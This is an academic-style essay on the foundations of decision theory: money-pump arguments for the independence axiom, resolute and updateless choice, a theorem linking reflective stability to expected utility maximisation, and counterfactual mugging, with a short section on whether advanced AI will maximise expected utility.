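The sophisticated chooser likes the top plan best but predicts that it won't follow that plan. If it refuses the lock, it will move the switch to A after tails, which gives it 2A. It prefers 2B less $100 to 2A, so it buys the lock. It could have had 2B without paying by refusing the lock and leaving the switch alone, so it is $100 worse off however the coin and the gamble turn out.

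*On The Independence Axiom* originally presented sophisticated choice as a way to escape money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that, on the usual definition, a sophisticated chooser can still be money-pumped, because it sometimes settles for a plan that is worse than another available one. The essay now includes a note conceding the point.

The $100 arguably bought something real, since the agent would have ended up with 2A without the lock. But the only obstacle to the free plan was the agent's own later choice. It would rather pay someone $50 to rewrite the way it decides, so that it sticks to its plans, than pay $100 for the lock. It is therefore not reflectively stable. A reflectively stable agent that violates independence would have to handle such decision trees in some other way.

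The coin game includes a direct preference between A and B, but Allais's original problem does not. In the hundred-ticket version from the previous section, people preferred lottery 2 to lottery 1 and lottery 3 to lottery 4, and all four lotteries covered the full set of tickets. Gustafsson has a separate money pump for preferences of this kind, which works as follows when applied to the tickets.

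The agent starts with a gamble that gives it lottery 4 if a coin lands heads and lottery 1 if it lands tails. After the toss, a seller will offer to replace lottery 4 with lottery 3, or lottery 1 with lottery 2, for $2. The agent will accept either offer if its preferences are strong enough. But the two swaps together leave the overall odds exactly as they were:

| Prize | Chance with no swaps | Chance with both swaps |
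|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| $2,400 | 50% | 50% |
| $0 | 33.5% | 33.5% |

If the agent foresees all this, it expects to end up with the same odds as it has now, but $2 poorer. Before the toss, the seller also offers to let the agent pay $1 to keep its original gamble and hear no more offers. The agent accepts, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. Yet it could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

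This argument relies on the principle that a gamble gets worse if every prize becomes smaller and the odds stay the same. Even very cautious agents should accept this. Gustafsson notes that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger principle of this type.

The pump with the lock applies only to an outright reversal, where the agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. The full independence axiom also forbids an agent that prefers A to B from being indifferent between the mixtures. To rule that out, Gustafsson makes A slightly worse, but still better than B. Since the agent was indifferent between the original mixtures, it must now prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with the worsened A. This is an outright reversal, so the pump applies. This step assumes complete and transitive preferences, whereas the pump for outright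 reversals doesn't need completeness.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a third way to handle the tree, resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute chooser compares all the plans at the start, adopts the best one, and follows it even when it would otherwise choose differently. In the game with the lock, it refuses to pay the $100 and leaves the switch at B. After tails, it turns down the sure million and takes its 90 per cent chance of $5 million.

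A seller who describes the game in advance can't impose a sure loss on this agent, because the agent carries out the plan it ranks highest among all those available. If another available plan were better in every case, any sensible ranking would have placed it higher. This protection requires the agent to rank whole plans, but the ranking doesn't have to satisfy independence.

Gustafsson considers six accounts of what a resolute chooser is doing when it sticks to its plan, and rejects them all. Thornley summarizes Gustafsson's chapter as a dilemma in which the agent either acts against its preferences at the moment of choice or has changed those preferences.

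Suppose the agent still prefers the sure million after tails. If it leaves the switch at B, it chooses the option it likes less, even though its preferences already include everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier justified this choice on the grounds that following the plan can give the agent better prospects than never adopting it. Gustafsson replies that this reason no longer applies when the agent has to act, because its alternative after tails is to abandon a plan it has already adopted, and it prefers to do that.

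Suppose instead that adopting the plan changes what the agent prefers, so that after tails it wants to keep the switch at B. The agent then has no conflict, but Gustafsson says that an agent that has to adopt new preferences to avoid exploitation has conceded that something was wrong with the old ones. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He adds that changing one's preferences is an option that was not in the original tree. If it is available, a seller can attach a cost to it. He makes a similar objection to agents that bind themselves to the plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast.

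His point about changed preferences is less decisive than it looks. Coming to want B after tails does not make an agent satisfy independence. If someone offers it 1A or 1B the next day, with no coin toss beforehand, it may take 1A again, and it may still prefer 2B to 2A. The money pump gives it a reason to change what it wants at one point in one decision tree, but no reason to bring its preferences among lotteries into line with expected utility.

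A defender of resolute choice can also describe the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps the agent cares about keeping to its plan, so that "a sure million after breaking the plan" is a different outcome from "a sure million". The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that risks an agent has already run can rightly affect its later choices. He gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children, who is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother wants her to have the treat and doesn't want to toss again, though she faces the same choice as before the toss.

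Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. The example therefore doesn't show that unrealised branches matter in themselves. He thinks it is irrational to care about sticking to a plan merely because one made it, or about having once had a better option, which he treats as a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this substantially restricts what an agent may rationally want, and so goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

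A money pump needs the same outcome to appear at several points in a decision tree. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* points out that this may be impossible if outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, including how it got there. The essay suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money, since its outcomes can appear anywhere in a tree. A rule that makes such an agent throw money away is a poor general rule. This test avoids the problem of impossible trees, but it doesn't rule out resolute choice, because a resolute agent that cares only about money doesn't throw any away.

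### What the dispute comes down to

The best reply to the dilemma is that the agent's preferences were always about whole plans. *On The Independence Axiom* makes this reply to Thornley, using the example of an agent that cares about how fast its wealth grows over its entire history. Both before and after the toss, such an agent wants to carry out the best overall plan. It prefers 1A to 1B when they are the only things at stake, but it never had a preference for the sure million after tails in the coin game. So it can refuse the million without acting against such a preference or having had to replace one.

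This seems to me a coherent answer to both halves of the dilemma, but it can require different choices from agents with the same preferences and the same options. Suppose two agents care only about money and rank lotteries in the same way. Both must choose between a sure $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. One has just seen a coin land tails, and would have got nothing on heads. The other never faced a coin toss. On this view, the first should gamble and the second should take the million. A critic will ask why heads should matter to the first agent's choice when it can no longer happen. The defender can reply that 1A is attractive because it is certain, and that no plan offered the first agent certainty before the toss, but the critic will answer that the agent can choose certainty now.

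The threat of sure loss doesn't favor either side here, because neither the resolute agent nor an agent that satisfies independence suffers such a loss. The critic's case depends on separability, the intuition that an agent should ignore branches that can no longer occur. But independence rests on a very similar intuition about Allais's tickets. Anyone who rejects that intuition will probably doubt separability too, so the money pump is unlikely to persuade them.

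The money pumps still show that an agent is exposed to sure loss in some decision tree if it violates independence and chooses at each point by considering only what can still happen. To avoid this while keeping its preferences among lotteries, it has to let unrealised branches affect its choices. Scott Garrabrant makes the same point when he objects that the arguments for utility assume an agent stops caring about the possibilities its observations rule out.

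An agent that does this needs to know which plan it is part of. To choose between a sure million and a gamble, it must know whether the offer followed some earlier chance event, and what would have happened otherwise. Most everyday choices follow countless such events. The agent therefore needs a starting point for comparing plans, and its choices may depend on which one it uses. An agent that satisfies independence avoids this problem because the branches that didn't happen don't affect how it compares its remaining options.

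### From rational agents to advanced AI

Some writers on AI use money pumps to argue that highly capable AI systems will avoid exploitation and will therefore behave as if they maximise expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky and splits it into three claims. The first is that an agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is open to exploitation. The second is that advanced AI won't be open to exploitation, because its developers will work hard to make it competent. The third is that knowing that a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

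Bales rejects the first claim because of continuity. He shows that an agent that refuses any risk of a bad outcome, like the drinker who would accept no chance of milk, will pay the same sum, such as a penny, to avoid that risk whether it is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. That looks odd, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything, since the penny removes a real risk. Gustafsson likewise calls his own argument for continuity "almost a money-pump argument". One could repair the prediction by assuming that advanced AI will avoid this kind of behaviour too, but Bales doubts that it necessarily will.

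Thornley's objection concerns completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank B against either A or a slightly worse version of A. It could then swap A for B, and B for the worse version of A, ending up worse off than it started. But it doesn't have to make the second swap, because it doesn't prefer the worse version of A to B. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Given some assumptions, this policy protects the agent from such losses without requiring it to act against a preference. He concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences, and therefore little reason to expect it to maximise expected utility.

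Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose, which is to model how a system behaves. He treats Thornley's question, whether the system will actually decide by maximising expected utility, as separate. The pump with the lock doesn't assume completeness, so even if Thornley is right, an agent with incomplete preferences can still be exploited by it if the agent reverses a preference as people do in the coin game.

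Bales accepts that money pumps are available for independence, but resolute choice is harder to dismiss in his setting than in Gustafsson's. Gustafsson asks what a rational agent may do, and objects that a resolute chooser acts against its preferences. Bales defines a system's preferences by how it would choose between two options. On that definition, a system that takes the sure million when offered it outright but refuses it after a coin toss just has dispositions that depend on what came before. Its developers could test it against every money pump in this section and find none that works. Predicting that a system will satisfy independence therefore requires evidence that its choices depend only on what can still happen, and its competence isn't evidence of that.

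Bales takes the failure of the simple argument as a reason to use several models of advanced AI rather than one. He adds that, at least sometimes, working out what goals a system is likely to develop matters more than formally modeling how it decides.

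## Must an agent that would choose a successor like itself maximise expected utility?

Money pump arguments assume that there is a seller and that the agent would rather keep its money. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* questions whether an argument about agents in general can assume either. There may be no money around, or the agent may enjoy going in circles, like a traveller who always wants to be in the next of three cities and willingly pays for every ticket. The essay's theorem needs no seller and instead concerns reflectively stable agents, which would hand over to a successor that acts as they do. According to the theorem, among agents whose choices depend only on the options in front of them, the reflectively stable ones are exactly the expected utility maximisers, in a slightly unusual sense of the term.

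Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, develops a similar idea. He calls a decision theory self-recommending if, when used to choose among decision theories, it permits choosing itself. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test, and argues that this counts against them. The succession theorem rules out every alternative, but it relies on a stricter test and a limit on what the agent may take into account.

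### The leader and the successor

In the essay, a scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action the agent can take. Every scenario has the same finite number of actions, at least two, and an action is identified only by its place on the list. The set of outcomes is also finite. The agent may take one action or randomise between several, in which case the result is the average of their lotteries, weighted by the probability it gives each action.

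The theorem's first condition is that the list alone determines what the agent does. This allows a very wide range of behaviour. An agent meets the condition if it always takes the first action, or if it always picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12. It fails only if something other than the list affects its choice, such as how it came to face that list. The essay calls the condition "consequentialism", but Hammond used that word for a related condition on decision trees, so "list-dependence" is less confusing.

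The second condition is reflective stability, which the essay defines with a retiring leader and a set of candidates to succeed them.

1. The leader picks a candidate, or randomises between candidates.
2. Chance selects a scenario, with probabilities that do not depend on the leader's pick.
3. The successor acts in that scenario, and the resulting lottery settles the outcome.

To the leader, each candidate is equivalent to a single lottery, the average of what the candidate would produce in each scenario, weighted by that scenario's probability. Choosing a successor is therefore also a scenario, in which the leader chooses among candidates instead of actions.

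A candidate is a valid successor if, in every scenario of the setup, it would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader would. A leader is reflectively stable if, in every setup with at least one valid successor, the leader's choice gives the same overall lottery as choosing a valid successor would. The leader may therefore choose a candidate who isn't a valid successor, if the overall lottery is the same. The essay uses this condition instead of the simpler rule that the leader must choose someone who acts identically, because a weaker assumption makes the theorem stronger.

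The common preferences in Yudkowsky's coin game fail this test. Suppose the leader prefers a sure $1 million (1A) to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million (1B), but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million (2A). The successor has an even chance of facing the choice between 1A and 1B, and otherwise gets nothing. One candidate would take 1A, as the leader would, and the other would take 1B. Choosing between these candidates amounts to choosing between 2A and 2B, so the leader picks the second candidate, who would act differently from the leader.

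### The proof

With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle. An agent that randomises among the lotteries on its list can reach any point in the region they span. Its free directions are those in which it could have moved from its chosen point without leaving the region. For example, if a leader takes 1A over 1B, the direction from 1A towards 1B is free.

The proof starts by showing that a stable, list-dependent leader never leaves a direction free in one scenario and the opposite direction free in another. The leader in the coin game does leave opposite directions free. When it takes 2B over 2A, it leaves the direction from 2B towards 2A free. In the triangle, this is opposite to the direction from 1A towards 1B, which it also leaves free. The two setups below show that this leads to a contradiction. In both, the successor has an even chance of facing 1A and 1B.

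| Setup | Candidate | Choice between 1A and 1B | Result in the other scenario | Overall chances of $5 million, $1 million and nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: the other scenario offers 2A and 2B | 1 (valid) | 1A | 2B | 22.5%, 50%, 27.5% |
| X | 2 | 1A | 2A | 0%, 75%, 25% |
| Y: the other scenario gives 2A whatever the successor does | 1 | Tosses a fair coin | 2A | 22.5%, 50%, 27.5% |
| Y | 2 (valid) | 1A | 2A | 0%, 75%, 25% |

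The leader has the same list in both setups, but stability requires it to end up with candidate 1's lottery in setup X and candidate 2's in setup Y. A list-dependent leader responds to the same list in the same way, so it fails to meet this requirement in at least one setup.

The general argument has the same form. Suppose a leader chooses lottery L in one scenario and M in another, and that for some change in probabilities *d*, it could have reached L + *d* in the first and M − *d* in the second. In setup X, the valid successor gives ½(L + M) and the other candidate gives ½(L + M − *d*). In setup Y, every action in the second scenario leads to M − *d*, so a candidate who chooses L + *d* in the first gives ½(L + M), while the valid successor gives ½(L + M − *d*). The leader again faces the same list of lotteries in both setups but must choose differently. A stable leader therefore always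 chooses a corner of the available region, because from any other point it could move both ways along some line. So it never gains by randomising.

The next step is to show that the set of free moves is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. Suppose the leader could have moved by *d* in one scenario and by *e* in another. Consider a setup in which these scenarios have probabilities *t* and 1 − *t*, one candidate is valid, and the other makes both moves. The candidates' overall lotteries differ by *td* + (1 − *t*)*e*. A stable leader takes the valid successor's lottery and so leaves this combined move free in its own scenario. The combined move cannot be zero, since *d* and *e* would then point in opposite directions.

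Convexity rules out cyclic choices for a stable agent. Suppose an agent chooses tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea. The first two choices leave the directions from tea to coffee and from coffee to milk free, so by convexity the direction from tea to milk is also free. But choosing milk over tea leaves the direction from milk to tea free, and a stable agent cannot have two opposite directions free. A money pump argument reaches the same conclusion but requires a series of trades and a fee.

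To find the utilities, we draw every free move as an arrow from a common point, and then draw the reverse of every arrow. Both sets of arrows are convex and they share no arrow, so by the hyperplane separation theorem a flat boundary separates them. With three outcomes the boundary is a straight line, and it passes through the common point because both sets contain arbitrarily short arrows. We then draw a perpendicular to this line, pointing away from the free moves. No free move goes forward along the perpendicular, so the lottery the leader chose lies at least as far along it as any other available lottery.

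The perpendicular has one coordinate for each outcome. A lottery's distance along it is, up to a change of scale, the sum of these coordinates weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. This is the expected utility formula, with the coordinates as the utilities. For the drinker who was indifferent between coffee and a 60 per cent chance of tea, the coordinates are proportional to 7 for tea, 1 for coffee and −8 for milk. Coffee is therefore 9/15 of the way from milk to tea, which matches the 60 per cent chance.

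Only one perpendicular can fit a given leader. If two did, someone could start from a lottery near the middle of the triangle, take an equal short step along each, and offer the leader the two resulting lotteries. Each perpendicular would require the leader to choose a different one.

The converse, that an agent that maximises expected utility would choose a successor like itself, is easier to prove. Without it, the theorem might describe agents that cannot exist. If the leader maximises expected utility, then in every scenario a valid successor does at least as well as any other candidate by the leader's utilities. It also does at least as well on average across the scenarios, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Randomising between candidates does not help, since it gives the same result as a single candidate that randomises in each scenario.

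### Ties and the missing continuity axiom

Lotteries on a line parallel to the boundary have the same expected utility, so the perpendicular cannot determine the choice between them. For the drinker, coffee and a 60 per cent chance of tea are one such pair. Under most theories the drinker may choose either, but the stability condition is stricter.

Suppose the drinker breaks ties by taking whichever option is listed first. A successor will face coffee and the gamble, with each order equally likely, so a valid successor takes each half the time. If another candidate, who always takes coffee, is first on the leader's list, the leader picks that candidate and gets coffee for certain. The leader then counts as unstable, even though it was indifferent between the results. Like the satisficer, it would pass the weaker test of Demski and his co-authors but fail the definition in the Alignment Forum's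 entry on *reflective stability*.

To be stable, the drinker must always break ties in the same direction. Applying the separation theorem again, this time only to moves along the boundary, gives that direction. The drinker then has a second set of utilities, such as 3 for tea, −5 for coffee and 2 for milk, which matters only when the first set produces a tie. On the second set the gamble scores 2.6 and coffee −5, so this drinker takes the gamble. With four outcomes there may be ties on the second set too, and a third set breaks them. In general the number of sets is one less than the number of outcomes. Theorists call such an ordering lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

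This is what the essay means by expected utility maximisation, but von Neumann and Morgenstern meant something different. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) verifies their theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4. The theorem assumes continuity, among other axioms, and derives a single utility function. The succession theorem does not assume continuity, and with three or more outcomes a stable agent's choices violate it. The drinker takes the 60 per cent gamble over coffee, and coffee over milk. Continuity requires the drinker to take some mixture of the gamble and milk over coffee too, but every such mixture gives less than a 60 per cent chance of tea, so the drinker takes coffee.

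No single real-valued function can represent these choices. At every level of expected utility between milk's and tea's, the drinker strictly prefers one lottery to another at the same level. A function that matched the ranking would have to give each level its own interval of numbers, separate from all the others. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels than fractions.

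If the only ties are exact ones like these, the difference from ordinary expected utility hardly matters. It matters more when the first set of utilities assigns two outcomes the same value. An agent could assign 2 to tea and −1 to both coffee and milk, and prefer coffee to milk only as a tie-break. It would accept milk instead of coffee for the slightest extra chance of tea. This agent is stable, so the claim that rational agents must be willing to trade off all their aims needs an argument other than stability.

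A theorist cannot bring arbitrary behaviour under the theorem by claiming that an erratic agent values all outcomes equally and so maximises expected utility whatever it does. The proof yields a perpendicular with a definite direction, and an agent that values all outcomes equally has no such perpendicular.

### Are the zero and unit only notation?

The essay calls the free choice of a utility function's zero and unit a "representational artifact". On this view, the agent has exactly one direction in which its chosen lotteries are maximal, and a theorist introduces the choice of zero and unit by writing that direction as a number for each outcome.

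A direction keeps the cardinal structure of a utility function. It drops the zero, which never affects a choice, and also the unit if the direction has no length. In the triangle, a direction is an angle. Once the best and worst drinks are known, a cardinal utility function for the three drinks is also a single number, coffee's position between milk and tea. Each number determines the other, so the direction contains the same information as the utility function, including the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between the drinks.

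The essay uses the point to criticise people who say that agents' utilities must be normalised before anyone can compare them. It argues that they need to explain why they start from numbers instead of directions. Yet comparing how much two agents gain from getting tea instead of milk requires a length for each direction. Setting every length to one is the obvious choice, but it makes the results depend on how finely the theorist divides the outcomes. With three drinks, the drinker's gap between milk and tea is about 1.40. If tea in a red cup and tea in a blue cup count as separate outcomes, the gap shrinks to about 1.22, even though the drinker doesn't care about the cup. The essay accepts that comparing agents requires a theory to justify the method, but starting from directions does not supply one.

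The essay also suggests that thinking in directions rather than numbers makes people less likely to imagine infinite utilities, since numbers can always be bigger. This may be a useful habit, but the theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, and any real-valued utility function on a finite set already has a highest value. The essay acknowledges that its proof does not work for problems with infinitely many dimensions, such as those of infinite ethics.

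### What the list leaves out

The theorem applies only if the agent could face any list of lotteries. As with money pumps, this assumption is a problem if outcomes include how the agent reached them. An action that keeps to a plan cannot lead to "a million after breaking the plan", so some of the lists used in the proof would be impossible. The chance of each scenario must also not depend on the successor, and the lotteries in each scenario must be the same whoever acts. The last condition excludes counterfactual mugging, where the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads.

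The essay expresses the hope that some version of the theorem will still apply to ordinary thought. Someone who settles on a plan, then observes something, and then acts on both has in effect chosen a successor by choosing the plan. The essay gives several reasons to doubt this comparison. People do not survey the whole tree before they think, they can care about the thoughts themselves, and they have to work out the lotteries rather than being given them. Thinking also improves their predictions, so the probabilities of later observations may depend on the thought. The essay therefore offers the comparison as a direction for research.

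Even within its own setups, the theorem depends heavily on list-dependence. A successor who faces 1A and 1B after a coin toss has the same list as someone offered them directly, so list-dependence requires both to act alike. This is decision-tree separability, one of the conditions in Hammond's derivation of independence. Reflective stability takes the place of his other main condition, dynamic consistency. Treating each candidate as one overall lottery also assumes that the agent ignores how chances are spread over stages. A reader who rejects separability in Hammond's argument has the same reason to reject list-dependence.

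List-dependence also excludes Thornley's proposed policy for agents with incomplete preferences, which is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. Two agents with the same list could follow this policy and choose differently because they had turned down different options.

Suppose the leader in the coin game now considers the list, how probable the scenario was beforehand and what would have happened otherwise, and acts on the plan with the best overall lottery. Like a resolute chooser, it takes 1A when someone simply offers the pair, but 1B after tails. When it chooses a successor for the coin game, it wants one who will take 1B after tails. A candidate just like itself will do that, so it has no reason to prefer anyone else. The leader is stable in this setup and keeps the preferences that violate independence, but the theorem does not apply to it because it can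 choose differently from the same list.

The contradiction in the proof also disappears. Suppose that, of all the overall lotteries available in setups X and Y, this leader likes the 75 per cent chance of $1 million best. In setup X it would take 2A in the other scenario, even though it would take 2B if someone offered it the two outright. Candidate 2 now acts as the leader would in both setups. If the leader instead liked candidate 1's lottery best, it would toss the coin between 1A and 1B in setup Y, and candidate 1 would be valid in both setups. Either way, the leader can respond the same way to the same list of candidates and remain stable.

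This agent is updateless. *On The Independence Axiom* draws on research into updateless agents when it suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be those that violate independence, so the theorem does not conflict with that suggestion.

Some agents may have to be list-dependent. A successor that has no record of how it came to face its options, and cannot work it out, has to act on the list alone. But a leader that can design its successor freely will often want to pass that record on. In the coin game, the original leader would most prefer a successor that takes 1B after the toss and 1A when someone offers the pair outright, and the essay allows candidates who are not list-dependent. So the leader's instability gives it a reason to change, but it would choose to consider more than the list, which it could do without adopting a utility function.

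## What does an updateless agent need in order to choose a policy?

An updateless agent has to decide which policy to follow. It decides once, using its prior, and needs only to find a policy that no other policy is better than.

### From policies to lotteries

An agent with *k* possible observations and *m* possible actions has *mᵏ* policies. The prior *P* gives a probability to each possible world *w*, and a world settles everything that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. A world and a policy *f* together determine an outcome, *o*(*w*, *f*). The chance of outcome *x* under policy *f* is the total probability of the worlds in which *f* leads to *x*:

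*L_f*(*x*) = the sum of *P*(*w*) over all worlds *w* in which *o*(*w*, *f*) = *x*.

Since the prior never changes, each policy has exactly one lottery. The barometer agent's four policies have these:

| Policy | Dry without umbrella | Carrying umbrella | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the barometer | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Defy the barometer | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Never carry | 60% | 0% | 40% |

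McAllister's formal statement of updateless choice uses two separate functions. One gives the probability of each possible course of events if the agent were to implement a given policy, and the other gives the utility of each course of events. The first function is enough to assign each policy a lottery over courses of events. The agent needs utilities only to score those lotteries, and it could use any other way of comparing lotteries instead.

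The agent needs only a crude way to compare policies. To find the best of 243 policies, it can keep the best one so far and compare it with the next, which takes 242 comparisons and no information about how much better one policy is than another. It doesn't need a full ranking. If following the barometer beats the other three policies, the agent can act even if its preferences among those three form a cycle. If two policies are unbeaten and the agent can't compare them, it can take either. It decides only once, so no series of swaps can leave it with something worse than it started with.

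An updateless agent can do worse if it doesn't choose its whole policy at once. In Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, as McAllister describes it, the agent picks the best action for the observation it has received and doesn't optimise the rest of its policy. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent that expects to choose $10 in the other case with a probability above two-thirds will choose $10 in this one. Dai's corrected version compares all four policies. Choosing $20 whichever way the coin lands yields $20 for certain, while the other policies yield $10 or nothing, so any agent that prefers more money to less will choose $20.

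### Counterfactual mugging as a choice between two lotteries

In Vladimir Nesov's original version of the problem, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the predictor asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, so it can't commit to a policy in advance. An updateless agent doesn't need to, because it can still work out which policy is best under its prior.

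| Policy | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | A loss of $100 | A gain of $10,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent compares the two rows as lotteries. Paying gives an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, and refusing gives $0 for certain. Nesov calculates that paying is worth $4,950 on average, but the agent needs only to prefer one lottery to the other, and it could prefer either. An agent that judges a lottery by its worst outcome refuses to pay, as an updating agent does, but it is still updateless.

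A symmetric variant distinguishes such an agent from one that updates. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | A gain of $9,900 | A gain of $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | A loss of $100 | A gain of $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | A gain of $10,000 | A loss of $100 |
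| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Once the coin has landed, paying costs $100 and doesn't change what the agent receives in that branch, so the updating agent refuses whichever way it lands and ends up with nothing. The updateless agent that judges policies by their worst outcomes always pays and gets $9,900. This is a strong case for choosing by policy, and it assumes only that $9,900 is better than nothing.

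The prior can also settle the choice without utilities. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a box that contains, with probability *p*, a rival being that pays $10,000 to any agent that would refuse to pay the original predictor. Otherwise the box contains the original predictor and its coin. An agent that would pay has a (1 − *p*)/2 chance of getting $10,000 and an equal chance of losing $100. An agent that would refuse has a chance *p* of getting $10,000 and can't lose anything. When *p* is at least one third, refusing is therefore better for any agent that prefers more money to less. When *p* is 0.2, paying doubles the chance of the prize from 20 to 40 per cent but adds a 40 per cent chance of losing $100. For this one choice, the agent then needs only a preference between the two lotteries.

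An agent that maximises expected utility over policies can pay in counterfactual mugging without violating independence. Readers sometimes see a violation because the agent would rather keep $100 than lose it, yet prefers the policy on which it loses $100 on tails. But independence concerns mixtures that share a common part, and these two lotteries don't share one, since the choice on tails also changes what happens on heads. The agent does give up decision-tree separability, because what it does on tails depends on what would have happened on heads. Separability is one of the two conditions from which Hammond derived independence, so the agent can still satisfy independence, but his derivation doesn't require it to.

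### From copies of a person to histories of programs

Dai reached updateless choice by doubting the Axiom of Independence. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), he considered indexical uncertainty, or uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives them vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The goal is for at least one of you to get an effective vaccine. If exactly one vaccine works, and *r* is the probability that it is A, the buttons compare as follows.

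| Button | The original gets | The copy gets | Chance that one of you is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | *r* |
| B | B | B | 1 − *r* |
| C | A | B | 1 |

Both people have the same evidence, so they press the same button, and C is best unless one of the vaccines is certain to work.

Suppose you think only about what happens to you. You have an even chance of being the original, so C looks like an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B. Independence implies that a mixture of two options can't be better than both of them, yet C is better than both. Dai argues that "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because whether you want A depends on what the other person gets. If you describe the consequences for both people, "we both get vaccine A" does have a definite value. But pressing a button then has the same consequences whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability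 of being one or the other doesn't affect the decision.

The game is weaker evidence against independence than it first appears. Under the fuller description, C leads to an outcome that neither A nor B can produce, so C isn't a mixture of A and B and the axiom doesn't apply to it. The example does show that the agent should evaluate one policy for both rooms. With one observation and three actions, there are three policies, and to choose among them the agent only needs to judge that protection is better than no protection.

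Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because what an agent does in one possible world can matter to what happens in another. When Dai asked what sort of decision theory could handle this, Nesov proposed that the agent make a single global decision among whole strategies, choosing the same action in situations it can't tell apart. He suggested comparing strategies by "expected utility (or some other order to that effect)", so this early sketch left the form of the ranking open.

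Two months later, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai described an agent that cares about how a collection of programs runs. Each program stands for a way the universe might be. The agent's utility function applies to the whole vector ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, which lists how each program runs. A probability for each program and a utility for each run are not enough in general, but Dai says they are enough in the special case where the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others.

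Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program with two possible runs, in which the agent starts with $100. If the agent is disposed to pay, it ends with $0 in the run where the predictor asks for money and $10,100 in the other, which gives the vector ⟨0, 10,100⟩. If it isn't, it ends with $100 in both runs, which gives ⟨100, 100⟩. Dai scores each policy by adding half of each balance, which gives 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing. An agent that scored each policy by its smaller balance would get 0 for paying and 100 for refusing, so it would refuse.

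In this calculation, the fair coin appears only as the two weights of one half, which are part of how the agent values a vector. If the agent knows how each run will go, every policy leads to one vector for certain, and the utilities of vectors only need to rank them. Doubling the high utilities and leaving the low ones alone would not change the agent's choice. Dai's formula takes an expected value over the agent's uncertainty about what a policy leads to, and only that uncertainty could make the size of the gaps between these utilities matter.

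### Garrabrant's argument that utility assumes updating

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematics of agents, argued in 2022 that updatelessness undermines the case for utility. He claimed that reflectively stable agents are updateless, meaning that after an observation they still care about the worlds in which they would have observed something else. He also claimed that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that, once you observe something, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently" (quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*). If both claims are right, none of those arguments applies to a reflectively stable agent.

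His example is Yudkowsky's coin game, in which the agent pays its second penny only after discarding the possibility of heads. An updateless agent never discards it. Garrabrant suggests giving it a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that violates independence. The agent then finds the lottery that each policy leads to and picks the policy with its favourite lottery. He doesn't deny that a rational agent can have a utility function, only that it must have one, and he doesn't claim to have a full decision theory to put in its place. By a utility function he means the cardinal kind. (His own alternative, geometric rationality, gives up independence for the sake of a kind of fairness.)

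Stable agents aren't always updateless. The barometer agent maximises expected utility, updates on the reading, and has no reason to change, because updating already leads it to the best policy. "Son of CDT" is stable too, but it takes account only of predictions that depend on it after it rewrote itself. Updating becomes unstable when payoffs depend on what the agent would have done after some other observation, or when its preferences among lotteries violate independence. In a world without predictors, then, an agent can be stable either by satisfying independence and updating or by violating independence and sticking to its policy, so stability alone is no reason to prefer either combination.

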